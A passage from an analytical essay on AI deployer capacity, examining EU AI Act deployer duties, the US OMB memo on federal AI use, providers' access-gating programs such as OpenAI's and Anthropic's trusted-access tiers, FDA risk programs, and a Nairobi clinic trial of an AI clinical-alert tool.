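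- **Escalation.** If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- **Response.** It must suspend use of a system that it has reason to consider a risk in this way.

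Deployers must also make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and people have a right to know when such a system makes or helps make certain decisions about them. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems and may not use one that should be in the EU's database but isn't.

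An overseer without time or authority, the kind that Kasneci and Kasneci call fictional, would not satisfy these rules. But Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources. It sets no minimum number of reviewers, no share of decisions that they must check and no deadline for noticing an error. A deployer that follows poor monitoring instructions may also miss a problem that the provider didn't foresee.

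Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes that this requirement covers public bodies. It also covers private organizations that provide public services and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, whom the system could harm, how people will oversee the system, and what will be done if harm occurs, including how complaints will be handled. These requirements come close to a direct assessment of deployer capacity. But the deployer does the assessment itself, and although it must send the results to the authorities, it doesn't need their approval to start using the system.

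None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now start on December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design stays the same.

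The amendment left Article 26 unchanged but lets deployers reuse parts of the privacy assessments they already write to comply with Article 27. The EU's AI Office must also prepare a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, to simplify the Article 27 assessment. These changes will save small public bodies time, but they could also make it easier to fill in the form without thinking about who will respond when something goes wrong.

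A deployer can also acquire heavier duties without realizing it. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, gives the example of a bank that builds a loan-scoring system on a rented model. The Act treats an organization as a provider if it turns a general system to a high-risk use. The July amendment requires the original provider to give the new one documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If it has, the bank would have to rely on the written agreements that the Act requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

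### What the US government requires of its own agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how US federal agencies use AI, replacing one that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the memorandum concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or other significant effects.

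Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it and assess its effects before and during use. They must train people to oversee it, make sure those people can intervene, and offer remedies or appeals to anyone affected by its decisions. The National Law Review lists these among the minimum practices, along with pausing or ending any use that doesn't comply. Agencies also need a plan for discontinuing a system that performs badly, and they must stop using it if they can't adequately reduce the risk.

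The right to appeal can expose errors that an internal reviewer may miss. An applicant with three children will notice if a benefits system has counted two, while an official checking hundreds of cases may not. An appeals office with enough staff can therefore improve monitoring as well as repair harm.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance. They can waive a requirement, but they must track waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The Biden memorandum also allowed waivers, but the explicit requirement to publish them is new, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The list of high-impact uses is also shorter and no longer mentions election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent, though it is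 not exhaustive.

The two administrations agreed on much of the substance but described the responsible officials differently. According to MeriTalk, a White House fact sheet recast each agency's chief AI officer as a change agent and "AI advocate" rather than an overseer of layers of bureaucracy. An official whose main job is to promote AI may find it awkward to switch a system off. The Federation of American Scientists calls the newer approach more flexible and more dependent on each agency. That could suit an agency with good staff but do little for one without them.

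*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) describes such documents as "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into structures and procedures that an agency can use. They are necessary because a benefits office can't tell from an instruction to use AI responsibly whom to train or when to pause. But they don't guarantee that agencies will follow the procedures well. When the memorandum came out, the analyst Anex-Ries told FedScoop that it kept the core requirements on paper and that it remained to be seen how faithfully agencies would carry them out.

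The memorandum binds federal agencies only. Charities, school districts and town halls would need rules from somewhere else.

### Whether a duty creates capacity

Ludovic Terren, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues in *Beyond Safe Models* (2025) that the AI Act's duties on deployers are mainly procedural, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight. They don't involve an assessment of whether the institution has the capacity, incentives and safeguards to use the system responsibly. A law can require a charity to oversee its chatbot even if the charity's only caseworker is too busy to do it. Under the Act, a multinational with lawyers and auditors gets the same risk classification as a small recruitment platform that buys a tool off the shelf.

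That criticism is slightly unfair, because Article 26 does require competent overseers with authority and support. It is stronger when applied to how compliance is checked. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. A deployer doesn't have to pass any comparable check before using the system, so the authorities may not learn that the deployer's overseers were incompetent until someone complains or gets hurt.

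The formula for expected harm shows how little a purely formal response could achieve. At present, about 9.3 of the second charity's ten dangerous outputs a month do harm. Suppose a new law leads it to name a responsible manager, adopt a policy and provide a phone number, but nobody gets more time to read transcripts. If escalation rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, d × e × r = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135, and about 8.7 of the ten still do harm.

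Reading 10,000 conversations a month at one minute each would take about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. The charity could save time by reading a sample or by using software to pick out answers that contain a date, but someone would still have to set this up and judge the results.

Defenders of deployer duties can reply that organizations build capacity when they have to. Under a legal duty, a manager who wants to hire a reviewer can point to the law instead of having to justify spending money to prevent harms that mostly fall on other people. If the duty is enforced, a company that monitors its system properly also no longer has to compete with rivals that save money by not monitoring theirs. Mengesha makes a similar point about preparing for AI disasters.

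Banking offers some support for this reply. In 2011, after the financial crisis, US regulators issued SR 11-7, guidance on the quantitative models that banks use to make decisions. As *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* explains, a bank has to manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused, even if a vendor built the model. The staff who own the model, an independent validation team and internal auditors share this responsibility. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", in which informed, objective people test a model's limits and object when they find a problem. Small banks still need these controls, though theirs can be simpler.

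The essay describes the same pattern in aviation, where airlines as well as aircraft makers must maintain staffed safety-management departments, and in drug safety, where hospitals help detect side effects that trials missed. These examples show that safety duties on operators are normal and that operators can carry them out. They don't show how much capacity the duties created, because the essay doesn't compare organizations before and after the rules. Banks also have money and examiners who inspect them regularly, both of which a housing charity may lack.

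Fines are a weak substitute for examiners when the deployer is small. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Agent Liability EU's *The Act*. For small companies, the lower of the two applies. Suppose a recruitment firm with a turnover of €500,000 uses a high-risk system to rank applicants, and a half-time reviewer would cost it €25,000 a year. The largest possible fine is €15,000, so a firm that cared only about money would save by not hiring the reviewer, even if it were fined every year. Lawsuits, lost customers, an order to stop using the system or a cheaper way to monitor it could make monitoring the less expensive choice.

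Regulators need capacity too. McDermid and colleagues point out that a specialized regulator such as the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has neither the legal power nor the capacity to consider AI risks outside its field. They suggest that national AI regulators could share their knowledge with it. When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, it cited delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that were supposed to check deployers.

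Some evidence suggests that organizations respond to pressure with paperwork first. The essay on deploying organizations cites a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries, conducted by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. About half of the people working on AI governance were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. The essay concludes from this that paperwork is spreading faster than technical skill. That may be right, but an association of privacy professionals is likely to reach many lawyers. Lawyers may also be more useful than engineers if they have the authority to stop a system and the engineers don't.

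A duty that an organization can't meet may also do harm. The charity might close its chatbot, which would protect tenants from wrong answers but leave some of them with no advice. Or it might officially ban AI while overworked staff keep using it through personal accounts. Such unapproved or undocumented use, which Thapa and colleagues call "shadow AI", happens without the logs and reviews that the duty was meant to produce. If something goes wrong, the caseworker named on the oversight plan may get the blame for a system she could barely influence. Singhal cites the researcher Elish's term for this, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

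In July 2026 the EU weakened a duty on deployers in Article 4 of the AI Act, explaining that it did not suit every organization and was a particular burden for smaller companies. The article covers every deployer, not only those with high-risk systems, so it would apply to a European housing charity. It used to require deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must support the development of that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

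The amended article also requires the European Commission and national governments to support deployers' efforts, for example by publishing practical examples. The Commission must also write guidelines on Article 26, with particular attention to small businesses and local public authorities. This help could make a volunteer better at recognizing wrong answers, but the charity would still have to give her time to check for them.

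## The view that providers should restrict access to deployers who can manage the risk

Even when Europe's duties on deployers take effect, nobody outside an organization will have to check the people who will oversee a high-risk system before the organization starts using it. The provider could check them, because most deployers need permission from the provider or a reseller to use the model. On this view, the provider should ask whether the organization can handle the model's failures, and refuse access if it can't.

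### The argument for a capacity gate

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For some uses, the harm a model does depends heavily on the deployer's capacity.
2. The provider can withhold access before any harm occurs.
3. Regulators are slower.
4. Therefore, when the stakes are high, the provider should ask for evidence of capacity before granting access.

Whether harm depends on a deployer's capacity is an empirical question, and an example about two invented charities can't answer it. A provider can withhold a model that it runs itself or supplies through a reseller, but it can't withhold an open-weight model.

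A government can close access to AI models very quickly. In June 2026, export controls that ERP Today's *life sciences AI* ties to cybersecurity concerns made Anthropic suspend two models. But the controls sorted people by nationality, which doesn't show whether an organization would catch a model's mistakes. Assessing thousands of organizations for that ability takes inspectors and standards, which the EU didn't have ready in time for its own rules.

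Whether a capacity gate gives the best result depends on how serious each harm is. Each charity's chatbot gives about 9,990 safe answers a month and ten dangerous ones, of which about 2.7 do harm at the first charity and 9.3 at the second. If one harm cancels out the good done by 500 safe answers, both chatbots do more good than harm, and the provider should supply both charities. If one harm cancels out 5,000 safe answers, it should supply neither. The gate gives the best result only if one harm cancels out between about 1,100 and 3,700 safe answers, because the first charity's chatbot then does more good than harm and the second's doesn't.

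This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that tenants whom the second charity can no longer help get nothing instead, and that the provider can tell the two charities apart.

### Four kinds of gate

An identity gate depends on who the applicant is. The provider might ask for a passport or a business registration number, or accept only American organizations. An intent gate depends on what the applicant is trying to achieve, and is meant to keep out people who mean harm. A use gate limits what anyone may do with the model, whatever their motives. A provider might let a town hall use its model to draft letters but not to decide benefit claims. A capacity gate depends on the applicant's ability to monitor the system, escalate problems and respond to them.

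The second charity would pass most identity and intent gates because it is registered, means well, and can quickly prove both. Only a capacity gate, or a use gate that covers legal advice, would stop it. Providers should refuse a criminal gang even if it has excellent monitoring.

Many programs also ask about account security, such as whether staff log in with a physical key. Good account security is a kind of competence, but it mainly keeps strangers out of the account and doesn't help a caseworker spot a wrong date.

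### OpenAI's review before launch

When OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 models in 2020, customers had to pass a review before launching a product built on them. OpenAI considered whether it supported that type of use, how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It judged a product safer if, for example, a person checked the output, the topics were limited, or the customer actively monitored the product.

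A later version of OpenAI's pre-launch review form mainly screened how customers would use the model, but it also included a few questions about their capacity to manage risk. It asked customers to describe their safety measures, such as human reviewers and monitoring processes. Customers also had to send a short video of the product handling several inputs, including an irrelevant or inappropriate one. OpenAI typically replied within two business days. Reviewers could see the product working but had only a written description of the organization behind it.

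OpenAI relaxed the process in steps. In November 2021 it dropped the waitlist for access but kept reviewing products before launch (OpenAI, 2021). In October 2022 it told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting a product, provided they followed its policies. A thread on its developer forum, *New Open AI App Review Process*, quotes the notice, and one participant called the arrangement "a sort of self-assessment". In March 2023 OpenAI removed the review altogether, which its *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* attributes to improvements in automated monitoring.

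Another reason, according to a spokesperson quoted by The Verge, was that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of the products it vetted. That could mean that the review achieved little, that customers improved their products to pass, or that those with bad plans didn't apply. In any case, automated monitoring only partly replaced the review, because it can detect a customer that sends spam but not whether anyone at a charity reads the transcripts.

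### Microsoft's Limited Access program

Microsoft introduced its Limited Access policy for facial recognition in June 2022. New customers had to apply for access, and existing customers had a year to get approval or lose the service. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company also withdrew features meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from a face. It did not think vetting customers was enough for these features, partly because researchers don't agree on what an emotion is. It kept them only for a few controlled uses, such as an app for people with disabilities.

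Microsoft offers its facial recognition service only to "managed customers", meaning those who work directly with a Microsoft account team, and bars police departments in the United States. Applicants choose a purpose from a list on the registration form. Microsoft approves them at its sole discretion, and they may then use the service only for that purpose. Microsoft says it might ask them to verify their information again, but it doesn't commit to a schedule.

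Microsoft's published registration rules restrict access based on who the deployer is and how it will use the service. A shop that used the service to recognize banned customers could wrongly identify an innocent person, and the harm would then depend on what the guard did next. The rules don't require the shop to provide information about the guard.

Microsoft handles language models differently. It says that by June 2026 most of the models it sold through its Azure cloud required no registration. Customers need approval to turn the content filters partly or fully off, or to change how Microsoft monitors for abuse, and only managed customers and members of certain programs can get it. An organization that leaves the safeguards on doesn't have to show that it can manage the risk, so Microsoft is relying on the safeguards to protect people if it can't.

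### Anthropic's conditions on high-risk uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closer to requiring deployer capacity. It sets extra conditions for uses that can affect a person's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood or access to housing, education and essential services. A qualified person must meaningfully review the model's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it as a decision. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, a license where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The deployer must also clearly tell the person affected that AI was involved.

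Suppose both housing charities used Claude. A chatbot that tells a tenant how long she has to contest her eviction is probably advising an individual on her legal rights, which the policy lists as high-risk. Someone qualified would then have to approve each answer before the tenant saw it. Even the first charity would break this rule, because its caseworker reads only a sample of the answers the next morning.

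The policy is even stricter about dangerous equipment. Someone qualified has to be able to monitor the machine and halt it whenever necessary. If the connection to Anthropic fails, the machine must shut down or stay in a safe condition. Limits on speed, force or dose must work independently of the model. At least for machines, these conditions cover response as well as monitoring.

However, customers accept these conditions by using the product and don't have to prove first that they can meet them. Anthropic's safeguards team looks for violations and may warn, limit or suspend a customer. But a record of what the model wrote doesn't show whether a lawyer read it before the customer sent it out. The policy is therefore a use gate that nominally requires some capacity, and any enforcement comes after a violation.

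Anthropic has also changed when its conditions for deployers apply. The older *Usage policy update* applied them only when consumers saw the model's output, and not to dealings between businesses. The current policy also covers decisions about people, so a bank that used Claude to recommend approving or refusing a loan would need a qualified reviewer even if the applicant never saw what Claude wrote.

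### The trusted-access programs of 2026

In cybersecurity and biology, the same help can serve a defender or an attacker. Providers have responded by giving the public a model with tight safeguards and vetted customers one with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to anyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is open only to vetted users, are the same model with different levels of safeguards.

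For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** is for people who protect systems, including individual researchers. They verify their identity, describe their work and state that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least weekly. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organizations that attack systems with permission in order to find weaknesses. They must also state that they do background checks and control the devices their staff use, and they must send evidence. Anthropic's target is two weeks.
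- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and flight operations. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

To get Red Team Access, a company with its own testing team has to name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also has to provide evidence of a security program, such as a SOC 2 Type II report or the cybersecurity section of its annual report. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor examines whether an organization's controls worked over a period of months. The audit can cover how the organization handles security incidents, so an auditor may already have looked at some of its escalation and response. But the audit concerns the company's own computer systems, and it wouldn't show whether anyone would notice that Claude had called a dangerous flaw harmless.

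Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Software enforces the limit on the number of users. The published rules include no regular renewal, but they do change. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login methods.

OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. Its Blue tier covers defensive work, and its Red tier covers authorized attacks and gives access to specialized models. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must verify their identity and use a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026, to meet the security requirements or lose access. Organizations fill in a form and may have to describe their cybersecurity capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside company, Persona, then verifies the business's identity before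 OpenAI checks its eligibility and suitability.

After OpenAI approves a customer, the customer does most of the checking. OpenAI's cyber access terms require customers to report any material change in what they told OpenAI, and to report suspected unauthorized use immediately. OpenAI can demand further assurances or suspend access. Its setup guide tells customers to name a human reviewer before they begin and to keep people involved in high-impact findings. This is good advice about capacity, but the guide is for organizations that OpenAI has already approved. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that asking for identification and intended uses won't prevent all misuse.

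In biology, OpenAI asks more about the organization itself. It offers a family of models called GPT-Rosalind to approved life-science organizations. *Request access* lists what OpenAI looks for: research with a clear public benefit, tight control over who can use the model, and strong governance, including processes for reporting misconduct and a named person accountable for safety. Applicants certify that their information is accurate, then go through a government ID check and give basic business details. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an older route for institutions that already have service agreements, in which OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use.

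A separate program gives organizations fuller use of OpenAI's general models for biology. Its terms, in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, come closest to limiting access to deployers who can manage the risk. They cover channels for staff to report misconduct, which is a form of escalation. They also cover a named lead who monitors for insider threats, responds to them and oversees the organization's use of the program. The customer must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

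But the applicant declares all this by ticking boxes on a form, and the controls are aimed at misuse. Suppose a lab's model misreads a table and recommends ten times the right dose for an animal study. The named lead is watching for an employee who asks how to make a virus more contagious, and has no particular reason to notice the dose.

Anthropic's biology program, developed with the US government, is newer. *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August 2026 that the first participants had enrolled, while the Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug-development queries for everyone else. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of US organizations had access to it. The launch announcement doesn't list what a lab has to prove to qualify.

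A provider could test capacity by giving an applicant a realistic failure to handle and timing how long someone with authority takes to act. None of these programs publishes such a requirement. As far as the public record shows, they check identity, purpose and account security, and rely on the applicant's own statements for most of the rest. OpenAI's suitability checks are private and could go further than its published rules.

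### Certified hospitals and pharmacies

Drug regulation sometimes makes access depend on the capacity to manage risk. A 2007 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require the maker of a risky drug to run a safety program called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Under some of the strictest programs, the maker may supply the drug only to certified hospitals, clinics or pharmacies.

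Zyprexa Relprevv, a long-acting injection for schizophrenia, is a good example. After fewer than one in 1,000 injections, too much of the drug enters the blood at once, and the patient may become delirious or lose consciousness. Nobody can predict which injections will do this. When the FDA approved the drug in 2009, it therefore required clinics to watch each patient for at least three hours, have ready access to emergency services, and make sure someone accompanied the patient home. A clinic without enough staff to watch patients could not offer the drug, however skilled it was at giving the injection.

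To become certified, a site typically appoints a representative, who completes training, signs an enrollment form and agrees to train the staff and follow set procedures. Distributors ship only to enrolled sites. The manufacturer runs the program, checks whether sites comply and can remove those that don't. The FDA decides whether a program is needed and what it should require, approves its rules and reviews the manufacturer's reports on how it is working.

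Some requirements are easy to inspect. CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells to attack cancer, can cause a dangerous immune reaction. Hospitals that gave these therapies had to stock at least two doses per patient of a drug that treats the reaction. An inspector can count doses much more easily than she can judge whether a nurse would recognize the reaction.

Evaluations of these programs have been disappointing. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department examined 49 of them in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Improve Drug Safety*. The FDA had judged that only seven met all their goals. Nearly half of the manufacturers' reports lacked information the FDA had asked for, and after several years the agency couldn't say whether the programs made patients safer. Poor data doesn't prove that a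 program fails, and the review covered many kinds of programs, including some without certification.

Some fast-acting fentanyl products are meant only for cancer patients whose bodies are already used to opioids, because they can kill anyone else. An FDA safety program required doctors to enroll and pass a knowledge test before prescribing these products to outpatients, and required pharmacies to enroll too. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (Rollman et al., 2019) reported that between 35% and 55% of patients who received the products were not used to opioids, depending on the method of counting. Doctors who had shown they knew the rule still prescribed the drug to many patients who should not have received it. The figure might have been higher without the program, but an AI provider that relied on training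 certificates and signed forms could expect a similar gap between what deployers promise and what they do.

A restriction of this kind can also be temporary. In June 2025 the FDA dropped the certification requirement for CAR-T therapies because cancer specialists had gained long experience managing the risks, though it kept the warnings on the label.

### Should a company decide?

Restricting access to deployers who can manage the risk would let a private company decide which public bodies may use an important technology. If an executive refused to sell a city a good chatbot, the city's voters couldn't remove that executive the way they can remove a mayor who buys a bad one. Providers already reserve wide discretion. Microsoft bars American police departments from its facial recognition service, and OpenAI can suspend a customer in its cyber and biology programs whenever it judges this necessary.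 Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it thinks the safeguards are adequate.

Defenders can reply that companies already choose their customers, and that published criteria are better than unexplained refusals. Many people would also welcome some of these refusals, including the one to police departments. But a city that fails a capacity test needs to know what it lacks and to be able to challenge the result. Anthropic lets applicants to its cyber program reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, which helps those who were missing a document, but Anthropic also judges the second application.

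The drug programs suggest a better answer, in which a public agency sets the criteria and the provider applies them. This makes the restrictions more legitimate, but it also brings back the slow regulator that they were supposed to make unnecessary. It also raises the question of which country's agency should set the criteria. When Anthropic reviews a power-grid tester together with the US government, a Portuguese applicant, unlike an American one, is dealing with a foreign government.

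Providers also have a financial incentive to approve customers, since refusing them means losing revenue, possibly to competitors that ask fewer questions. OpenAI's early review is consistent with this concern. It approved nearly everyone and ended as the company tried to grow, though OpenAI said it ended the review because its monitoring had improved. Contracts can further weaken a provider's incentive to screen customers carefully. Under OpenAI's cyber and biology terms, customers other than some government bodies must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties if a violation of the terms causes harm. This gives customers a reason to be careful, but it also reduces what OpenAI stands to lose by approving an unsuitable customer.

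Providers also have an incentive to be selective, because a disaster at a customer can damage their reputation far more than the account was worth. OpenAI tells applicants for Daybreak that a purchase doesn't guarantee access. The incentive to protect their reputation is probably strongest for catastrophes that make headlines. If the second charity's tenants miss their court dates one at a time, few people will connect the losses with the provider.

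Companies can also profit from refusing access. Some makers of brand-name drugs cited their safety programs when they refused to sell samples to competitors who needed them to develop cheap generic versions. Congress responded in 2019 with a law that lets those competitors sue for samples. An AI provider could be similarly tempted to decide that a customer building a rival product lacks the capacity to manage the risk.

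Finally, access restrictions could entrench large organizations. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher among the organizations eligible for GPT-Rosalind at its launch. Tarre's *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (2026) reports that the first participants in OpenAI's cyber program also included large companies. Microsoft's rule is the clearest example because it limits facial recognition to managed customers, and a customer cannot ask to become one.

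Providers make some allowances for smaller applicants. Individuals can get Anthropic's Defense Access. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and shows a recent example of its work. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidized use to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan with free seats for academic labs, but only at US universities.

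These measures help most when the obstacle is price or paperwork. Restricting access by actual capacity would be harder on small organizations, because capacity is mostly people's time. Free credits won't give the second charity someone to read 10,000 conversations a month. A federation of housing charities might be able to run one chatbot for all its members and pay one team to monitor it, much as small clinics refer patients to a certified hospital.

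### Gating uses or autonomy instead

A provider could give every organization access but restrict what the system may do until the organization has shown that it can manage more. A new deployer's system might only look up information at first. Later it could draft messages for a person to send, and eventually send them itself. The provider would ask for evidence of capacity only before the riskier steps.

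Providers already do some of this. Anthropic's cyber program normally covers only an organization's own systems, and serving outside customers needs separate approval. A security firm can get approval to use Claude for clients if its staff review all the work and the clients never see the model's raw output. It can also apply to sell a defensive product, but for now only one in which customers can't direct the model. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI has a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work, which it monitors more strictly, and a Research tier for frontier biology, which requires further review.

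When a provider restricts only some features, a deployer that is refused them can still use the rest of the service, so mistakes in judging capacity do less damage. The provider can enforce some limits technically, for example by preventing an agent from making payments. The limits also reduce harm at every deployer, including those least able to manage the risk.

The limits are harder to enforce when a deployer builds its own software around the model. The provider sends back text and can't always tell whether a person will read it or a program will act on it. Even when the provider's own software requires a click to approve each message, a tired employee can click without reading the message.

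Requiring a human reviewer also brings back the capacity problem. If a caseworker must approve every answer about evictions, the second charity has the same 167 hours of work a month that it couldn't staff, and it will have to close the chatbot or approve answers without reading them. It could do without a reviewer only if the chatbot gave tenants the charity's phone number instead of answering questions about evictions.

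## Does the same model do better when the organization using it does more?

If real organizations that put more work into using a model safely got barely better results, there would be little reason to give deployers legal duties or to deny some of them access.

### The ideal experiment

Researchers could test this by giving the same model to 100 charities and picking 50 at random for extra help, such as paid hours for reading transcripts and a manager with the authority to stop the chatbot. They would compare how many tenants came to harm in each group. Random selection matters because a charity that chooses to monitor carefully probably also has more experienced staff and newer leaflets, and either could explain better results.

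The researchers would have to assign each charity as a whole to one group, because even a million conversations at one charity would teach them little about the other 99. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, describes trials that randomize facilities in the same way. It also describes "type 3" trials, which mainly test an effort to put a tool into practice rather than the tool itself.

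Outsiders would need to look for harm the same way at every charity. A charity that reads its transcripts finds more errors than one that doesn't, so a count of reported errors would make the careful charities look worse. A larger experiment could also give half of each group a better model. That would show whether a charity's own efforts still matter much when the model makes fewer mistakes, which is the main dispute between people who want to improve the model and those who want to improve the deployer.

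No published study appears to have tested this for safety. *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, is the nearest in design. The researchers told some of the firms how others had reorganized their work around AI, and those firms found 44% more uses for it. Researchers can therefore vary organizational know-how at random, at least among startups. But the experiment was about business performance, and a firm that finds more uses for AI doesn't necessarily catch more of the AI's mistakes.

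### A tool that checks clinicians

The most detailed evidence on safety comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the clinics' electronic records. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns one of three colors:

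- **Green** means no concerns, and the clinician sees a checkmark.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or ignore it.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem, such as missing vital signs. The clinician has to view and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can still leave the decision as it was.

Unlike the charities, where people check a model, Penda uses a model to monitor clinicians' work. The mistakes in question are mostly the clinicians' own, and the clinicians have to respond to the model's warnings. Penda's experience is therefore good evidence on whether an organization can get its staff to act on warnings, but weaker evidence on whether staff catch the model's errors.

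From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Afterwards, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The researchers therefore looked for mistakes in the same way in both groups, whether or not anyone at the clinic had noticed them.

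### Visits "left in red"

In the first month, Penda trained the clinicians but did little to manage how they used the tool. Its managers tracked one number, the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final response on at least one part was red. If a clinician fixes the problem behind a red alert, the tool runs again and will probably return yellow or green. A high rate can mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or read them and disagreed.

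The left-in-red rate started at 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and in March began actively managing how clinicians used the tool. At each clinic they appointed a strong performer as "peer champion" to help colleagues use it. Clinicians received weekly coaching and learned their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their colleagues. Managers also coached them to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, because a warning is of little use when it concerns a drug the patient has already collected.

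The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it. Part of the fall came from clinicians with the tool making fewer mistakes to begin with, since the share of their visits that started red fell from 45% to 35%. They also seem to have fixed more of the problems that the tool found. Roughly one in six visits that began red ended without a red alert at the start, compared with more than two in five by the end, though these figures are approximate because a visit can also turn red later. The clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates got worse again toward the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that they may have been generally disengaged.

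The physicians' ratings improved too. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than colleagues without it, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. A negative number means clinicians with the tool made more errors.

| Type of error | First month (training only) | Main period (active management) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |
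| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations (tests) | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |

In the main period, the tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Over the whole study, the median visit took clinicians 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, possibly because of the extra care. At a clinic with 60 patients a day, the difference would add more than three hours of work a day.

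An infant's death shows what can happen when a warning doesn't reach anyone who acts on it. During the first month, the infant came to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda doesn't know whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably or record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

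### Other explanations for the improvement

Penda randomized access to the tool but not active management. The evidence for active management is therefore a before-and-after comparison, which may also reflect the month's practice clinicians had by March.

The software around the model had also improved between the two periods, though the model itself was the same. In the first month, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that many alerts came too late because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the alerts to stop them from calling for tests that its clinics didn't offer.

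Coaching might also reduce errors without any AI. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced simple decision trees for common conditions along with other quality improvements, and within a year adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. To separate the effect of the coaching from that of the AI tool, Penda would have needed a group of clinicians who got only the coaching.

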